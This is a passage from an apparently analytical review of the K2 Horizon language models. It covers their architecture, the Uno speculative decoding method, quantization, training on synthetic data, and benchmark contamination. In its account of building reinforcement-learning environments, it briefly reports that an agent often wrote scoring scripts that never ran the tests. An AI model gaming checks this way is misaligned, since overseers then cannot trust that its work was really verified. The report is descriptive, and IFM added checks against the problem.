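Here *x* is the token's vector, *Wᵢ* is one of the four chosen matrices, and *pᵢ* is the router's weight for that matrix. The sum covers only these four. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four matrices out of 64, so the layer can compute values in very different ways for different tokens.

SiLU is a function that multiplies a number *z* by 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero, so 3 becomes 2.86 and −3 becomes −0.14. Without it, using four matrices would be the same as using one matrix that is their weighted average. IFM had to add SiLU because a value matrix, unlike an ordinary feed-forward expert, does not already contain such a function.

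The 64 value matrices in one layer hold about 168 million weights, which would total 8.1 billion if all 48 layers used MoVA. The published parameter count fits better with 45 layers, which would hold 7.5 billion. The three layers without MoVA are presumably the ones that also have no ordinary experts. Value matrices therefore make up about a fifth of the model, while a standard design would use only 0.13 billion parameters for them.

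The cache does not grow, because the layer mixes the four results before storing anything. It stores one value per token, the same size as in ordinary attention. MoVA changes only how the layer computes each token's value, so existing fast software for the rest of attention still works.

MoVA adds a small amount of computation but does not enlarge the cache. MBZUAI said at the launch that MoVA improves reasoning "without adding more computation", but the model multiplies each token by four value matrices instead of one, which increases its active parameters by about 0.35 billion, or 8%.

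### Does MoVA work?

IFM's main evidence is a comparison between the 36B-A4B and the dense 32B, which it trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The sparse model uses about a seventh as many parameters per token. At the end of pre-training, it trailed the dense model by 1.2 to 3.7 points on four tests. After mid-training, the two were nearly level:

| Score after mid-training, % | 32B | 36B-A4B |
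|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.3 | 79.5 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 87.6 | 88.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 83.7 | 81.3 |
| GSM8K | 95.8 | 94.9 |
| AIME 2026 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 91.2 | 92.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 89.3 | 90.7 |

The averages are 88.5 and 88.4. This comparison is better than one between the models as launched, because the 32B that IFM released in September had not completed its final training.

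The result shows that the sparse design as a whole is efficient, but not how much MoVA contributed, because IFM changed several things at once. The 36B-A4B also has ordinary experts in its feed-forward layers, a gate on its attention, and fewer and narrower layers, and it was trained with a peak learning rate more than twice as high. Ordinary experts alone could account for most of the saving, since many developers use them for this purpose.

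A cleaner test would compare the 36B-A4B with a version of the same size without MoVA. IFM could build that version by replacing the 64 value matrices with one and using the freed parameters for 28 more feed-forward experts per layer, making 128 instead of 100. If the model with MoVA still performed better, IFM would have good evidence that value matrices are a better use of those parameters than more experts.

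According to IFM's Hugging Face page for *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scores higher than IFM's model on GPQA Diamond and lower on the programming test Terminal-Bench. These differences reveal little about the architecture because Alibaba trained its model on different data.

### A gate that can amplify

The 36B-A4B also has a gate on the output of attention. For each token, the layer computes a list of factors from that token's vector and multiplies each number in the attention output by its own factor. A factor near zero suppresses part of the information that attention brought in.

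Other developers have often computed these factors with the sigmoid function, whose results always lie between 0 and 1, so the gate can weaken the output but never strengthen it. At the start of training, when the gate's inputs are close to zero, it roughly halves the output.

IFM used softplus instead:

*softplus(z; β) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))*

Its result is always positive but has no upper limit. At *z* = 0 it equals (log 2)/β, so the K2 Team set β to log 2, about 0.693, to make the starting factor exactly 1. An untrained gate then leaves attention as it was. With this β, the formula simplifies to log₂(1 + 2^z), which makes it easy to compare the two gates:

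| Input to the gate | Sigmoid factor | Softplus factor |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3.17 |

*K2-Horizon* gives a theoretical argument for softplus. In 2023 Ma and colleagues showed that attention with a single gated head can express as much as attention with many heads, if the gate can represent the ratio between the two outputs. That ratio can be greater than 1, which a sigmoid can't produce.

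The limit may matter less in practice, because the layer then multiplies the gate's output by another matrix, and training can enlarge that matrix to make up for a gate that can only shrink values. Softplus does give the model a more natural starting point, but finding out whether it also gives a better finished model would require testing the two gates in otherwise identical models.

### Grouped RMSNorm

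As a token's vector passes through many layers, its numbers can become very large or very small. Most modern language models control this with RMSNorm, which divides each number by the root mean square of the whole vector:

*yⱼ = xⱼ / √(mean of all xᵢ²)*

A small constant inside the root, left out here, prevents division by zero. Typical results are around 1, but a single one can be much larger. In the vector (8, 0, 0, 0), the mean of the squares is 16 and its root is 4, so the 8 becomes 2. No result can exceed the square root of how many numbers the vector contains. That limit is 2 for four numbers and about 72 for the 5,120 numbers in the 32B model. The K2 Team argues that such outliers can destabilize the training of wide models.

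Grouped RMSNorm splits the vector into groups and normalizes each one separately. If the example is split into (8, 0) and (0, 0), the 8 becomes 1.41, which is the square root of 2. The limit now depends on the size of a group, not on the full width, so developers can make a model wider without raising it:

| Model | Width | Groups | Limit with ordinary RMSNorm | Limit in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
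| 0.9B | 1,536 | 1 | 39 | 39 |
| 3.7B | 2,560 | 2 | 51 | 36 |
| 7B | 4,096 | 4 | 64 | 32 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 4 | 72 | 36 |
| 36B-A4B | 2,560 | 2 | 51 | 36 |
| 375B-A23B | 6,144 | 1 | 78 | 78 |

The flagship model uses a single group, which is the same as ordinary RMSNorm, although the technical report's introduction lists "Grouped RMSNorm across the family" as a contribution. The flagship is the widest model and could benefit most from a lower limit.

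The K2 Team says Grouped RMSNorm substantially improved stability, but the training records only partly support this. The flagship did have by far the most trouble with loss spikes. However, the 7B, which uses Grouped RMSNorm, needed more rollbacks than the 0.9B, which doesn't. The models also differ in size, data and learning rate, so two runs that differed only in normalization would be better evidence.

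### Uno: drafting and checking with one model

Uno drafts several tokens and checks them in one pass, like the speculative decoding that IFM offered with K2 Think. This uses arithmetic capacity that would often sit idle while the processor reads weights from memory. Speculative decoding usually needs a second, smaller model to write the drafts, but Uno gets them from the main model itself, using an adapter.

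The adapter is a set of small corrections to the model's weight matrices. For a matrix *W*, the drafting pass uses *W + (α/r)·UD*, where *U* and *D* are two thin matrices, *r* is their shared inner dimension and *α* sets the correction's strength. With *r* = 128, correcting a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix adds about 1 million weights to the original 16.8 million. For the whole 7B model, the adapter has about 0.35 billion parameters, or 5% of the model's size. IFM distributes it as a separate download, *K2-Horizon-7B-Uno* (2026), which users add to the ordinary 7B.

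Suppose the text so far ends with "The capital of the Emirates is", and Uno drafts a block of *B* = 4 tokens. It places three random tokens after "is" and runs the model once. The adapter is off for "is" and on for the random tokens, so the first new token, "Abu", comes from the unchanged model. In the same run, the three random positions produce predictions for the tokens after "Abu", perhaps "Dhabi", a comma and "which". Turning random tokens into text this way is a single-step form of diffusion, the method behind most image generators.

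Uno then runs the unchanged model over the draft to get the probability *p* that it assigns to each drafted token. The token's probability with the adapter on is *q*. Working from left to right, Uno accepts each token with probability min(1, *p/q*). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens whose *p* is higher than their *q*, with probability proportional to *p* − *q*.

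### Why the text stays the same

This rule gives exactly the same probabilities as the unchanged model. Suppose that after "Dear" the unchanged model would write "Sir" 60% of the time and "Madam" 40%, while the drafts contain "Sir" 80% of the time and "Madam" 20%. Uno accepts a drafted "Sir" with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%, so an accepted "Sir" makes up 60% of all cases. It always accepts a drafted "Madam", which makes up another 20%. In the remaining 20% it rejects "Sir", and the only possible replacement is "Madam", which brings the total for "Madam" to 40%.

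The same holds for any number of tokens. Each token appears through acceptance with probability min(*p*, *q*), and through replacement with probability *p* − *q* if that is positive. The two add up to *p*. A bad adapter can make Uno slower but can't make its answers worse, apart from tiny rounding differences.

Speed depends on how often Uno accepts the drafts. In the example it rejects 20% of them. This rate equals the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, a standard measure of how much they differ. IFM froze the rest of the model and trained the adapter mainly to reduce this distance. Training used 7 billion tokens and, for the 7B model, took about 60 hours on 64 H200 processors.

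Each cycle takes two passes and produces at least two tokens, because the first is always kept and the second is replaced if rejected. If Uno accepts the whole block of *B* tokens, the checking pass adds one more, for a total of *B* + 1. Uno therefore produces between 1 and (*B* + 1)/2 tokens per pass, or at most 2.5 with a block of four. The 7B model averaged 1.9 with blocks of four.

When serving a single user, the processor can check more than one draft at a time. In that case, Uno takes likely tokens for each position in a block of 16, keeps the 32 most probable opening sequences and checks them together. This raised the 7B model's average to 2.7 tokens per pass.

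### How much faster?

MBZUAI claimed at the launch that the technique speeds up the models "by roughly 3X". Sahoo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, IFM's paper on Uno, give "up to 3×" in the abstract. Their detailed results are lower, and by November the technical report claimed only "up to 2.2×":

| Model and adapter | One request at a time | Largest batch tested |
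|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 7B, Uno | 2.2× | 1.5× |
| K2 Horizon 0.9B, Uno | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| Qwen3-8B, Uno | 2.5× | 1.6× |
| K2 Horizon 7B, Uno-Plus | 2.4× | 1.5× |

The largest batch tested for K2 Horizon was 64 requests. The 7B model with Uno generated 405 tokens per second for a single request and 5,255 in total for 64 requests, or about 82 per request. The total for 64 requests probably matters more to developers of AI agents, because a single agent task can send many requests at once.

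The claimed 3× speedup may come from counting tokens per pass instead of time. On Qwen3-8B, Uno produced an average of 5.97 tokens per cycle of two passes, or almost three per pass. But each pass takes longer than an ordinary one because it processes a whole block, so the speedup was 2.5×. The difference is largest for the 0.9B, which produced 1.73 tokens per pass for one user but ran only 1.2 times as fast. Its 2 GiB of weights are quick to read, so it probably has less waiting time to save.

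The Uno timings are also slightly artificial because they don't come from real conversations. Sahoo and colleagues first measured the average number of tokens per pass on real benchmarks. They then timed the software on random inputs of about 1,000 tokens and outputs of about 8,000, forcing it to accept tokens at that average rate. This method stops a model from looking fast merely because its answers are short.

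Sahoo and colleagues also compared Uno with two methods that use a separate drafting model, EAGLE-3 and DFlash. On Qwen3-8B, Uno was 20% faster than DFlash, the better of the two, for a single user and 7% faster at the largest batch. It used about 8 GiB less memory, partly because its drafting and checking share one cache. Pure diffusion models can be much faster for a single user. DiffusionGemma, for example, reached 836 tokens per second, but it scored lower than the 7B on all but one of their shared tests and slowed down badly under load.

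The adapter also shortened reinforcement learning (RL) training by up to 40% for maths and code. Sahoo and colleagues trained the adapter before RL, then left it unchanged while RL altered the main model. Afterwards, it produced only 6% fewer tokens per pass.

In early December 2026 IFM released Uno-Plus, a revised adapter with an added module that works through the draft in sequence. *IFM K2-Horizonシリーズ向け推測デコーディング適応器Uno-Plus公開* (2026), Local Model Watch's article on a Japanese site about locally run models, gives figures from IFM's model card. The 2.4× in the table is an average over five benchmarks. On another test, SPEED-Bench, the gain ranged from 1.09× to 1.83×. It was smallest for 64 requests with short inputs, and rose to 1.68× for 64 requests with inputs of 32,000 tokens each. Long inputs need large caches, so the processor again spends more of its time waiting for memory.

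The first Uno adapters covered only the 7B and 0.9B models. Uno-Plus also covers the 3.7B and both sparse models, according to Local Model Watch's *「K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B-Uno-Plus」テキスト生成モデル* (2026) and *「K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-Uno-Plus」テキスト生成モデル* (2026).

MBZUAI named one more innovation at the launch, "dynamic model routing", which sends each task to the cheapest suitable model. The technical report does not include it among its main contributions.

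### Fitting the models into memory

The 36B-A4B takes up slightly more memory than the dense 32B, but the processor reads 9.9 GiB of weights per token instead of 62.4 GiB. The difference shrinks when a server handles many requests together, because their tokens go to different experts and the processor has to read more experts' weights.

IFM also publishes compressed versions, which store each weight in fewer bits. For the flagship, it compressed only the experts that the router chooses among, because they hold 97% of the parameters:

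| Flagship version | Bits per expert weight | Weights (GiB) | Average of seven tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (original) | 16 | 706 | 91.7 |
| FP8 | 8 | 364 | 91.8 |
| NVFP4 | 4 | 214 | 91.2 |

Compressing attention as well would have saved only another 6 GiB and lowered the scores in IFM's tests.

The 4-bit version, which uses a format for Nvidia's Blackwell processors, also rounds the numbers that enter each expert, using a scale that the developers fix in advance from sample text. An expert that the router rarely picks would process little of that text, so its scale might be too small for the largest numbers it later receives. IFM therefore sent every sample token through all 192 experts. This may make some scales larger than necessary and the rounding coarser, but the K2 Team judged that less harmful than cutting off large numbers.

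For personal computers, IFM offers five of the models in GGUF, a format for programs like Ollama and LM Studio. Compression costs the large models nothing measurable, but it hurts the small ones:

| Average of seven tests, % | Original | 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4-bit (Q4_K_M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36B-A4B | 85.3 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| 32B | 84.7 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| 7B | 79.4 | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| 3.7B | 73.2 | 71.4 | 66.3 |
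| 0.9B | 58.8 | 57.9 | 53.5 |

Some compressed versions score up to a point higher than the originals, so differences of that size are probably noise. The two smallest models lose five to seven points, which is too much to be noise. These models are for phones and watches, where memory is tightest and users have the most reason to choose the 4-bit version. The 7B loses only two points, and at 4 bits it should take up roughly 5 gigabytes, which a high-end phone can hold.

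Separate versions for Apple computers use the MLX format. On a Mac Studio with an M4 Max chip, the 4-bit 36B-A4B generated about 60 tokens per second and used up to 26.5 gigabytes of memory. Reading so few weights per token helps it reach this speed, which is practical for a model that came close to the dense 32B.

Compressing the weights does not shrink the cache, which becomes the larger problem in long texts. The 7B's cache takes 144 KiB per token, so 1 GiB of memory holds about 7,300 tokens, or roughly 5,500 English words. A text that filled the model's 512K-token window would need 72 GiB, more than four times as much as the uncompressed weights. A phone therefore cannot use the full advertised window. Even on servers, two sample vLLM commands set the limit at 128K tokens, a quarter of the maximum. IFM's command for the 36B-A4B spreads the model over two processors, and vLLM's own command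 for the flagship spreads it over eight. The K2 Team says it is working on a way to compress the cache and will release it separately.

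## What were the K2 Horizon models trained on, and who wrote it?

K2 Horizon differs from K2-V2 even more in its training data than in its architecture. IFM pre-trained K2-V2 mostly on human-written text and added long chains of reasoning only in mid-training. For K2 Horizon, IFM included about 10 trillion tokens of model-written text in pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B generated most of that text, and IFM did not check most of the answers in it.

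### The corpus by kind

The 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models share one corpus of 22 trillion tokens. This table, compiled from *K2-Horizon*, shows roughly how much text of each kind the K2 Team prepared and what share of training it planned to give it:

| Kind of text | Prepared (trillions of tokens) | Planned share, % | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.5 | 36.8 | People, and models that rewrote web pages |
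| Texts based on search results | 3.2 | 16.4 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Source code | 3.0 | 13.4 | Mostly people |
| Mathematics with reasoning | 3.3 | 12.7 | Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B |
| Programming tasks with solutions | 1.6 | 11.6 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| 17 languages other than English | 1.9 | 5.0 | Mostly people |
| Instructions and conversations | 0.8 | 4.1 | Various models |

In the final mix, the team moved about four percentage points from web text to mathematics and the other languages. The 375B model started training before the data were finished, so its first 7 trillion tokens came from an earlier mix. The team chose the proportions for the remaining 8 trillion so that the model's overall mix would match that of the smaller models.

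The figure of 10 trillion synthetic tokens is probably too low. The four kinds of text that come mainly from models (search-based texts, mathematics, programming tasks and instructions) alone make up 45% of the plan, or 9.9 trillion of 22 trillion tokens. But 5.6 trillion of the prepared web tokens come from Nvidia's public datasets, and models produced about three quarters of those by rephrasing web pages, translating them or turning them into question-answer pairs. Synthetic text therefore probably makes up more than half of the corpus.

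The rest of the web text comes from TxT360-v2, IFM's extension of the TxT360 corpus. IFM added two web collections, ClueWeb and HPLT, and removed duplicates across all the sources. Three classifiers then scored the quality of 7.75 billion documents. Each document's highest score determined its tier, even if the other two were low. The two best tiers hold 1.9 trillion of the 6.75 trillion tokens.

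IFM also added a few questions to the end of each longer document in the top tier, such as how many times the letter "g" occurs in it. A program computes the answers, which the K2 Team calls exact by construction. Letter counts are exact, but answers about the most frequent verbs or place names may not be, because the program identifies these with a small language-analysis tool that can mislabel words.

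The 17 languages are very unevenly represented. French, with 753 billion tokens, and Arabic, with 512 billion, make up more than two thirds of the total. Bengali, Urdu, Malayalam and Filipino together have 17 billion, less than 1%.

### Mathematics: 250 million problems, told several ways

The mathematics pipeline starts from the same 250 million problems that IFM used in K2-V2's mid-training. Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B wrote solutions with their reasoning, and the team dropped any that did not finish within 15,500 tokens. This left 800 billion tokens from Qwen3 and 424 billion from GPT-OSS.

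GPT-OSS then rewrote Qwen3's solutions as study guides (566 billion tokens) and as dialogues such as debates, interviews and conversations between two students (1.5 trillion tokens). These rewrites make up more than 60% of the mathematics data. They add new wording and explanation but no new problems.

The problems are also less varied than their number suggests, because programs generated over 80% of them from templates. The team looked at the problems with the longest solutions, expecting to find the hardest, and found that most involved checking whether a large number was prime or finding its factors. Such problems make up 4% of the collection but account for 70% of the GPT-OSS solutions that ran over the limit.

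A smaller part of the data is simulated tutoring. One copy of GPT-OSS plays a student who sees only the problem. Another plays a teacher who also has the reference answer but must not reveal it. The student attempts a solution, the teacher responds to mistakes with questions, and the dialogue ends when the teacher accepts the answer. The team generated 8.1 million dialogues, or 38 billion tokens, from 3.6 million hard problems, with the prime-number questions removed.

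These dialogues were supposed to show a student responding to feedback, but the teacher accepted the first attempt in 50–80% of them. When the teacher used less reasoning effort, the average number of student turns rose from under 2 to as high as 3.3. The team did not check whether the students in those longer dialogues had made mistakes or the teacher had rejected correct answers.

### Code: 259 million invented tasks

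IFM had no comparable collection of programming problems, so GPT-OSS-120B had to invent them. A model that receives the same request over and over tends to write similar problems, so the team built each prompt from three random ingredients:

- one of 1,304 standard algorithms and data structures
- a snippet of 20 to 30 lines of real Python code, as inspiration for the setting and style
- a set of attributes, which the team calls "diversity knobs", such as the difficulty, the field of application and how precisely to state the task

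One prompt might combine a shortest-path algorithm, a snippet from a booking website and a vague request from a hospital manager. The attributes alone allow 50.3 million combinations, and pairing them with the algorithms gives about 66 billion. The team went through 57 million Python files five times, asked for one task per file each time, and kept 259 million tasks after filtering.

GPT-OSS also solved the tasks, but nobody ran the programs. Solutions with reasoning came to 761 billion tokens, and a version with only the task and final answer came to 790 billion. The team saved another 543 billion tokens of longer solutions for mid-training.

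Even tasks about the same algorithm share only about 1% of their five-token sequences, so the random ingredients seem to prevent near-copies. But the tasks still picked up habits from the teacher, GPT-OSS, which ended 73% of them with "Good luck!", often followed by a rocket emoji. The team could easily delete that phrase, but a habit in how GPT-OSS approaches problems would be much harder to spot.

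### Texts based on retrieved documents

The third pipeline addresses a different gap. Information about a topic is usually spread over many web pages, and few of those pages show someone planning under constraints or weighing evidence. IFM therefore had GPT-OSS write such texts from documents in the corpus:

1. The team indexed 994 million documents from IFM's and Nvidia's web data, split into 4 billion short passages, so that a program could search them by meaning.
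2. Starting from questions on the website Quora and in a public dataset, a model wrote deeper follow-up questions, about 6 million in all.
3. For each question, the program retrieved the eight most relevant documents in full.
4. GPT-OSS received the question, the documents and a template, and wrote the text. There are 58 templates for genres such as legal memoranda and lesson plans, 47 for ways of reasoning, and others for planning and data science.

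The result is 1.1 billion texts totaling 3.18 trillion tokens. The published dataset, IFM's *Pretrain-Behaviors*, also covers games and changes of format. Unlike the mathematics and code data, these texts contain only the model's final output, not its reasoning.

Retrieval gives the model facts to work with, so it depends less on its memory, but the text it writes may still use those facts incorrectly. There are also nearly 190 texts for every question, so the same documents must recur many times in different genres.

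### Measuring variety by compression

The training data contains trillions of tokens, too many for anyone to find every repetition by reading. The K2 Team wrote a compression program, WZIP, to measure how repetitive the data is. Like other compressors, it replaces a repeated stretch of text with a short reference to an earlier occurrence. If 100 megabytes shrink to 25, the compression ratio is 4. More repetitive data has a higher ratio.

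Repetition across documents shows in how quickly the ratio rises as the program compresses more of them together. A thousand texts from one template may each look varied, but together they contain many stretches that the program can replace. The ratio rises only slowly for natural web text and code. The search-based texts nearly matched that trend, while texts from an earlier version of their pipeline, without retrieval or diversity knobs, were clearly more repetitive.

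This is good evidence against repeated wording, but compression can't detect repeated ideas. Two essays that make the same argument in different words count as varied under WZIP. Some of the diversity knobs change a text's mood, audience or narrative structure, which could improve the ratio without adding much for a model to learn. The team treats the ratio as a proxy and uses it alongside other checks.

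### Is a wrong answer worth keeping?

IFM did not compare most of the mathematics solutions with reference answers. The K2 Team argues that a model learns from every token in a document, each of which is an example of what should follow the text before it. If a solution contains "2 + 2 = 5", the "5" is a bad example, but the tokens around it may still be good ones. A solution with a wrong final answer can contain thousands of tokens of valid algebra, notation and technique. Removing every such solution would waste those tokens and remove hard problems more often than easy ones, making the data less varied.

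The team removed defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as unfinished answers and endless loops. It also checked answers where this took few resources. For 44 billion tokens of instruction-following data, programs checked whether responses met requirements such as a word limit, and the team kept only those that met all of them.

The argument works best if errors are rare and random, because a model trained on many correct examples can average out scattered mistakes. But GPT-OSS wrote most of this data, and one model is likely to make the same mistake on many similar problems. Errors also spread within a solution. After one false step, the next tokens may be reasonable continuations of a false statement, and training on them would teach a model to continue confidently from an error. Users also care most about the final answer, though it's only a few tokens long.

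The K2 Team reports no experiment that trains the same model with and without a correctness filter, so it is hard to say how much the errors hurt performance. The strong mathematics scores show that the data are useful, but filtered data might have worked as well or better. In the last phase of fine-tuning, the team went back to selecting for correctness, replaying only the agent sessions that had succeeded.

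### Choosing the mix

The team considered three mixes of the same sources: one heavy in web text, one in mathematics, and one in SFT-style data (instructions and conversations). Testing them at full size would have required several very large training runs, so the team forecast the results in two stages.

First, it trained 33 small models on each mix, with between 36 million and 1.5 billion parameters and at most 59 billion training tokens. It measured their prediction error on several kinds of held-out text and fitted curves relating the error to the number of parameters and training tokens. It then extended the curves to predict the errors of models with 3.6, 7.0 and 31.2 billion parameters after 20 trillion tokens.

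Second, it converted the errors into scores on 13 benchmarks. For each benchmark, a regression on earlier experimental models (up to 7 billion parameters) estimated how the score depends on the errors. The regression also used the probability a model assigns to its own answers to the benchmark's questions, which takes little compute to measure and is a sign of whether the model can answer them correctly.

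| Average of 13 benchmarks | Measured, 1.5B | Forecast, 3.6B | Forecast, 7.0B | Forecast, 31.2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 36.6 | 51.8 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| SFT-heavy | 40.5 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 55.1 |

The SFT-heavy mix clearly won the real test at 1.5 billion parameters, but the forecast put it last at every larger size. The maths-heavy mix came second at 31.2 billion parameters, with a score of 56.7. IFM trusted the forecast and chose the web-heavy mix.

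The forecast was a bold extrapolation to models about 20 times larger than the largest small model, trained on about 340 times as many tokens. The team did not train a full-size model on either rejected mix, so the forecast remains untested. They also do not report whether the method correctly predicts the SFT-heavy mix's lead at 1.5 billion parameters, a check that would have needed much less compute.

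The K2 Team explains the reversal by saying that larger models benefit more from varied web text. The forecast does not fit this explanation very well, because the web-heavy lead is 2.2 points at 3.6 billion parameters and only 2.3 at 31.2 billion. If the reversal is real, it probably depends more on the number of training tokens than on model size.

Limited data was another good reason to avoid the SFT-heavy mix. Training on 20 trillion tokens would have required 2.6 trillion tokens of instructions and conversations, and IFM had prepared only about 0.75 trillion. It would have had to repeat them three and a half times, and the small training runs were too short to measure the effect of that repetition. The forecast difference was also only about two points. The team concluded that new and varied data had helped more than adjusting the proportions.

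### Learning from pull requests

For mid-training and post-training, IFM assembled 106 million documents and agent sessions, totaling 1.17 trillion tokens. The most important source was PRism, a collection built from pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, with a description and often a discussion. IFM kept pull requests that maintainers had accepted, that changed one to fifteen files, and that had at least a short description.

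Pull requests record what a developer changed but seldom the thinking behind it, so IFM had Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B add explanatory text to about 21 million of them. For each one, the model wrote a task description, the developer's supposed reasoning before each edit and a closing summary. A program then inserted the real files and edits between these passages. After filtering, 14.6 million documents remained, totaling 181 billion tokens.

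All the code in these documents is real, which is a major advantage over invented tasks. The reasoning is less authentic because the model wrote it after seeing the finished change, so it probably includes fewer false starts than a real developer's would.

In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used pull requests in mid-training, turning the changes into search-and-replace edits. They wanted to know how much of the skill of editing a large program could come from training instead of elaborate agent software.

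IFM also had agents do the work themselves. GPT-OSS rewrote pull requests as assignments, and Qwen3.5 attempted them in a sandbox containing the project as it was before the change. Nobody verified these solutions, so the team gave more hints for large changes to keep the tasks manageable. This added 2.3 million sessions totaling 70 billion tokens.

The project was in a folder called "/workspace" in all of those sessions, so the model learned to expect it there. In evaluations where the project was in a different, unstated location, the model used twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40%. The team varied the folder from the fourth stage of mid-training onward. The main worry about repeated errors in unverified answers is that a model will learn them just as readily.

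IFM did require working tests for reinforcement learning, which needs tasks that a program can score. An agent built the sandbox and the scoring script for each task. The script had to reject the original program and accept the developer's real solution. In early runs, the agent often wrote a script that never ran the tests. After adding checks for this, IFM had about 64,000 working environments, of which it rated 38,000 high quality.

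### An adviser that has seen the solution

A model trained to imitate a teacher usually can't do better than the teacher's attempts. IFM tried to get around this limit by giving the teacher help that does not appear in the recorded session.

For coding and science tasks, the help came from a second model, the adviser, which had access to the reference solution and the hidden tests. The adviser reviewed the solver's work just before submission. If something was missing, the adviser wrote a short doubt in the first person, and the software inserted it at the start of the solver's next round of reasoning. The solver then had to do more work before it could submit again. The adviser could point to a weak spot but was not allowed to reveal the answer or anything from the hidden tests.

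Suppose a solver fixes a date error for new records and prepares to submit, but the hidden tests also cover old records. The adviser might insert the thought that the solver has only tried records created today. The solver would then have to test an old record, find the fault and repair it.

IFM ran the solver on 168,990 tasks, and it completed 91,466 (54.1%) without help. The team reran the failures with the adviser, and the solver completed another 31,954, which raised the total to 73.0%. On one set of difficult terminal tasks, the completion rate rose from 30.5% to 66.9%. On science and mathematics tasks, where the solver had already completed 87.4% without help, the rate rose by only 2.7 points.

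Some of that increase would have come from a second attempt even without the adviser. The K2 Team notes that the figures measure how many tasks produced a usable session, not how much the adviser improves a single try. To measure the adviser's contribution, IFM would have to rerun the same failed tasks without it.

The recorded sessions also omit the rejected draft and present the adviser's doubt as the solver's own. Training on them may teach a model to test its work more widely. But the doubts came at the right moment because the adviser knew the solution, and the finished model has to decide when to keep checking without knowing the solution.

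For long documents, IFM used a simpler version of the idea. The teacher saw only a few short passages, wrote a question about them and answered it. The training example replaced those passages with the entire document, up to 512,000 tokens long, so the question is harder for the student than it was for the teacher. This produced 6.5 million conversations totaling 211 billion tokens.

### Searching for test questions

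To find contamination, the K2 Team adapted an Allen Institute for AI tool that searches for runs of eight tokens shared by a training document and a test question. The tool extends each match as far as possible and gives more weight to rare phrases. IFM deleted every document that scored at least 0.85.

When the team compiled its figures, it had removed 88,625 documents from 30 datasets. MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, accounted for almost 85% of the matches. AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond had none. The figures exclude the Arabic data and the instruction data, where the team had found another 8,462 documents but had not finished removing them.

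This improved on K2 Think, but the K2 Team acknowledges that the search misses paraphrased and translated questions, a considerable gap in a corpus with so much rewritten text. If a test problem was among the 250 million mathematics problems, the search might delete the original and its solution but miss a dialogue that discusses the same problem in other words.

The K2 Team scanned the data for matches with 208 benchmarks but removed the matches for only 18, which it describes as the ones it reports results on. The detailed list includes neither SWE-bench Verified nor Terminal-Bench, although the team uses both to present K2 Horizon's abilities as an agent.

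SWE-bench Verified matters most here because, like PRism, it is built from pull requests. Each of its 500 tasks comes from an accepted pull request in a well-known Python project, and a model has to make a change that passes the project's tests. If PRism contains those pull requests, the training documents could include the solutions.

Other developers exclude these projects. *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*, from Nebius, a cloud company that also sells access to K2 Horizon, describes collecting about 640,000 pull requests. Nebius left out every project in SWE-bench and copies of them. The K2 Team lists its rules for PRism in detail, and they include no such exclusion. Many of the benchmark's pull requests could have passed the listed rules.

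The team may have excluded the solutions from the training data without mentioning it. But the question matters because the small models lead by so much on this test. The 7B scored 72.4% and the 3.7B 65.6%, while the best rivals in their size groups scored 50.8% and 41.2%. IFM could settle the question by publishing the list of projects in PRism or by searching PRism for the 500 pull requests. Until then, these two scores deserve more caution than the rest.

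### How much came from the teachers?

The K2 Team names the models that wrote all or most of about 8.2 trillion tokens of IFM's synthetic pre-training text. GPT-OSS-120B accounts for about nine tenths of these tokens, and Qwen3-32B for the rest. If IFM used each text once, GPT-OSS-120B wrote around a third of the pre-training data for the four mid-sized and small models.

The later stages used newer and stronger teachers:

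| Data | Tokens (billions) | Main teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about long documents | 211 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
| Reasoning added to pull requests | 181 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
| Coding sessions from pull requests | 70 | GPT-OSS-120B (tasks), Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (solutions) |
| Office work with files | 52 | Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Chains of related pull requests | 7 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

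For the final fine-tuning, IFM relied mainly on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write and solve tasks. The K2 Team says this improved the model but gives no measurement. Moonshot had released Kimi K3's weights less than six weeks before K2 Horizon came out. The Abu Dhabi K2 models therefore learned from Moonshot's models, but they have no other connection with them.

IFM had to filter out traces that the teacher models left in the data. Many of the teachers produced reasoning that identified them as Claude or ChatGPT. In one snapshot of the data, 9.2% of the examples mentioned a "desired oververbosity" level that no instruction had set. Such phrases suggest that some teachers were trained on output from other companies' models, which would make the origins of K2 Horizon's habits even harder to trace.

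IFM still contributed substantially by designing the pipelines, selecting the documents and building the sandboxes. The adviser and the long-document method also produced examples that a teacher model could not reliably have produced alone.

But IFM relied on outside models more heavily than it had for K2-V2, and much earlier in training. When MBZUAI called K2 Think V2 "sovereign", that model's base had at least been trained mostly on human writing. K2 Horizon's base models had already been trained on trillions of tokens generated by OpenAI's and Alibaba's models before mid-training began.

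## How were the K2 Horizon models trained, and how much computing did the line take?

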